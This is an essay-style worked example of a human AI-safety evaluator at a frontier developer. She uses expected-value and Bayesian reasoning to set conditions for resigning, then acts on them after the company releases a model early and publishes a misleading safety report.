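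Suppose an evaluator has an offer from a frontier developer to test its models for dangerous abilities. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the company is careful. In invented units, a year of her work would do 4 units of good at a careful company and 3 units of harm at a careless one, where it would mostly provide cover. She could do 1 unit of good at a university. Taking the job is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3, or 1.9, so she accepts. Before she starts, she writes down three conditions:

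1. The company releases a model that failed a test for dangerous abilities before her team has repeated the test and confirmed the fix.
2. Her managers give more than a quarter of her time to capability work for two months in a row.
3. The company forbids her to say in public that she favours a law to slow AI development.

If one of these happens, she will object in writing within a week, and resign if the company hasn't fixed the problem within thirty days. She gives copies to two friends outside the industry, one of whom thinks she shouldn't take the job.

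A year later, her team tests a new model and finds that it can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Engineers add a filter that blocks questions about making one. Her team needs three weeks to repeat the test, but the company releases the model after nine days because a rival is about to release one. The published safety report describes the filter and implies that it has solved the problem. She objects in writing. Her managers say the filter almost certainly works. They also remind her that her replacement would be less careful, and offer her a bigger team and a promise to wait for the repeat test next time.

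She could easily find these arguments persuasive, so she should ask which of them she hadn't considered when she wrote the list. She already knew that fixes usually work, that rivals would be close behind and that somebody else could do her job. Only the offer is new, and it concerns the next model, while the thirty days give the company a chance to deal with the current one.

She should also choose conditions for leaving that a careful company would rarely trigger. Suppose a careful company would have a 10% chance of doing this in a given year, and a careless one a 50% chance. If it happens, the probability that hers is careful falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.15), or about 32%. Another year of her work there is then worth about −0.8 units, compared with 1 at the university, so she should leave. If careful companies also had a 40% chance of doing it, the probability would fall only to 65%. Staying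 would still be worth about 1.6 units, so the condition would make her leave when she should stay. On her numbers, she should leave once she thinks the chance that the company is careful is below about 57%.

Her managers agree to repeat the test at once, and the filter passes. But they refuse to correct the report, which still doesn't admit that nobody had tested the filter before the release. The company was lucky that the filter worked, and it has now twice chosen not to tell the public about the missing test. She should leave because it hasn't put that right. Before she does, she should ask a lawyer whether the report was misleading enough to break SB 53. If she has reasonable cause to think so, she can tell the attorney general while she is still an employee, and it would be illegal for the company to punish her for it.

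More of her shares vest in two months, a month after the thirty days run out. Her colleagues tell her that nobody would blame her for waiting. She resigns on the thirtieth day and publishes a short statement saying what her job was and why she left. The lawyer has already checked it for confidential details.
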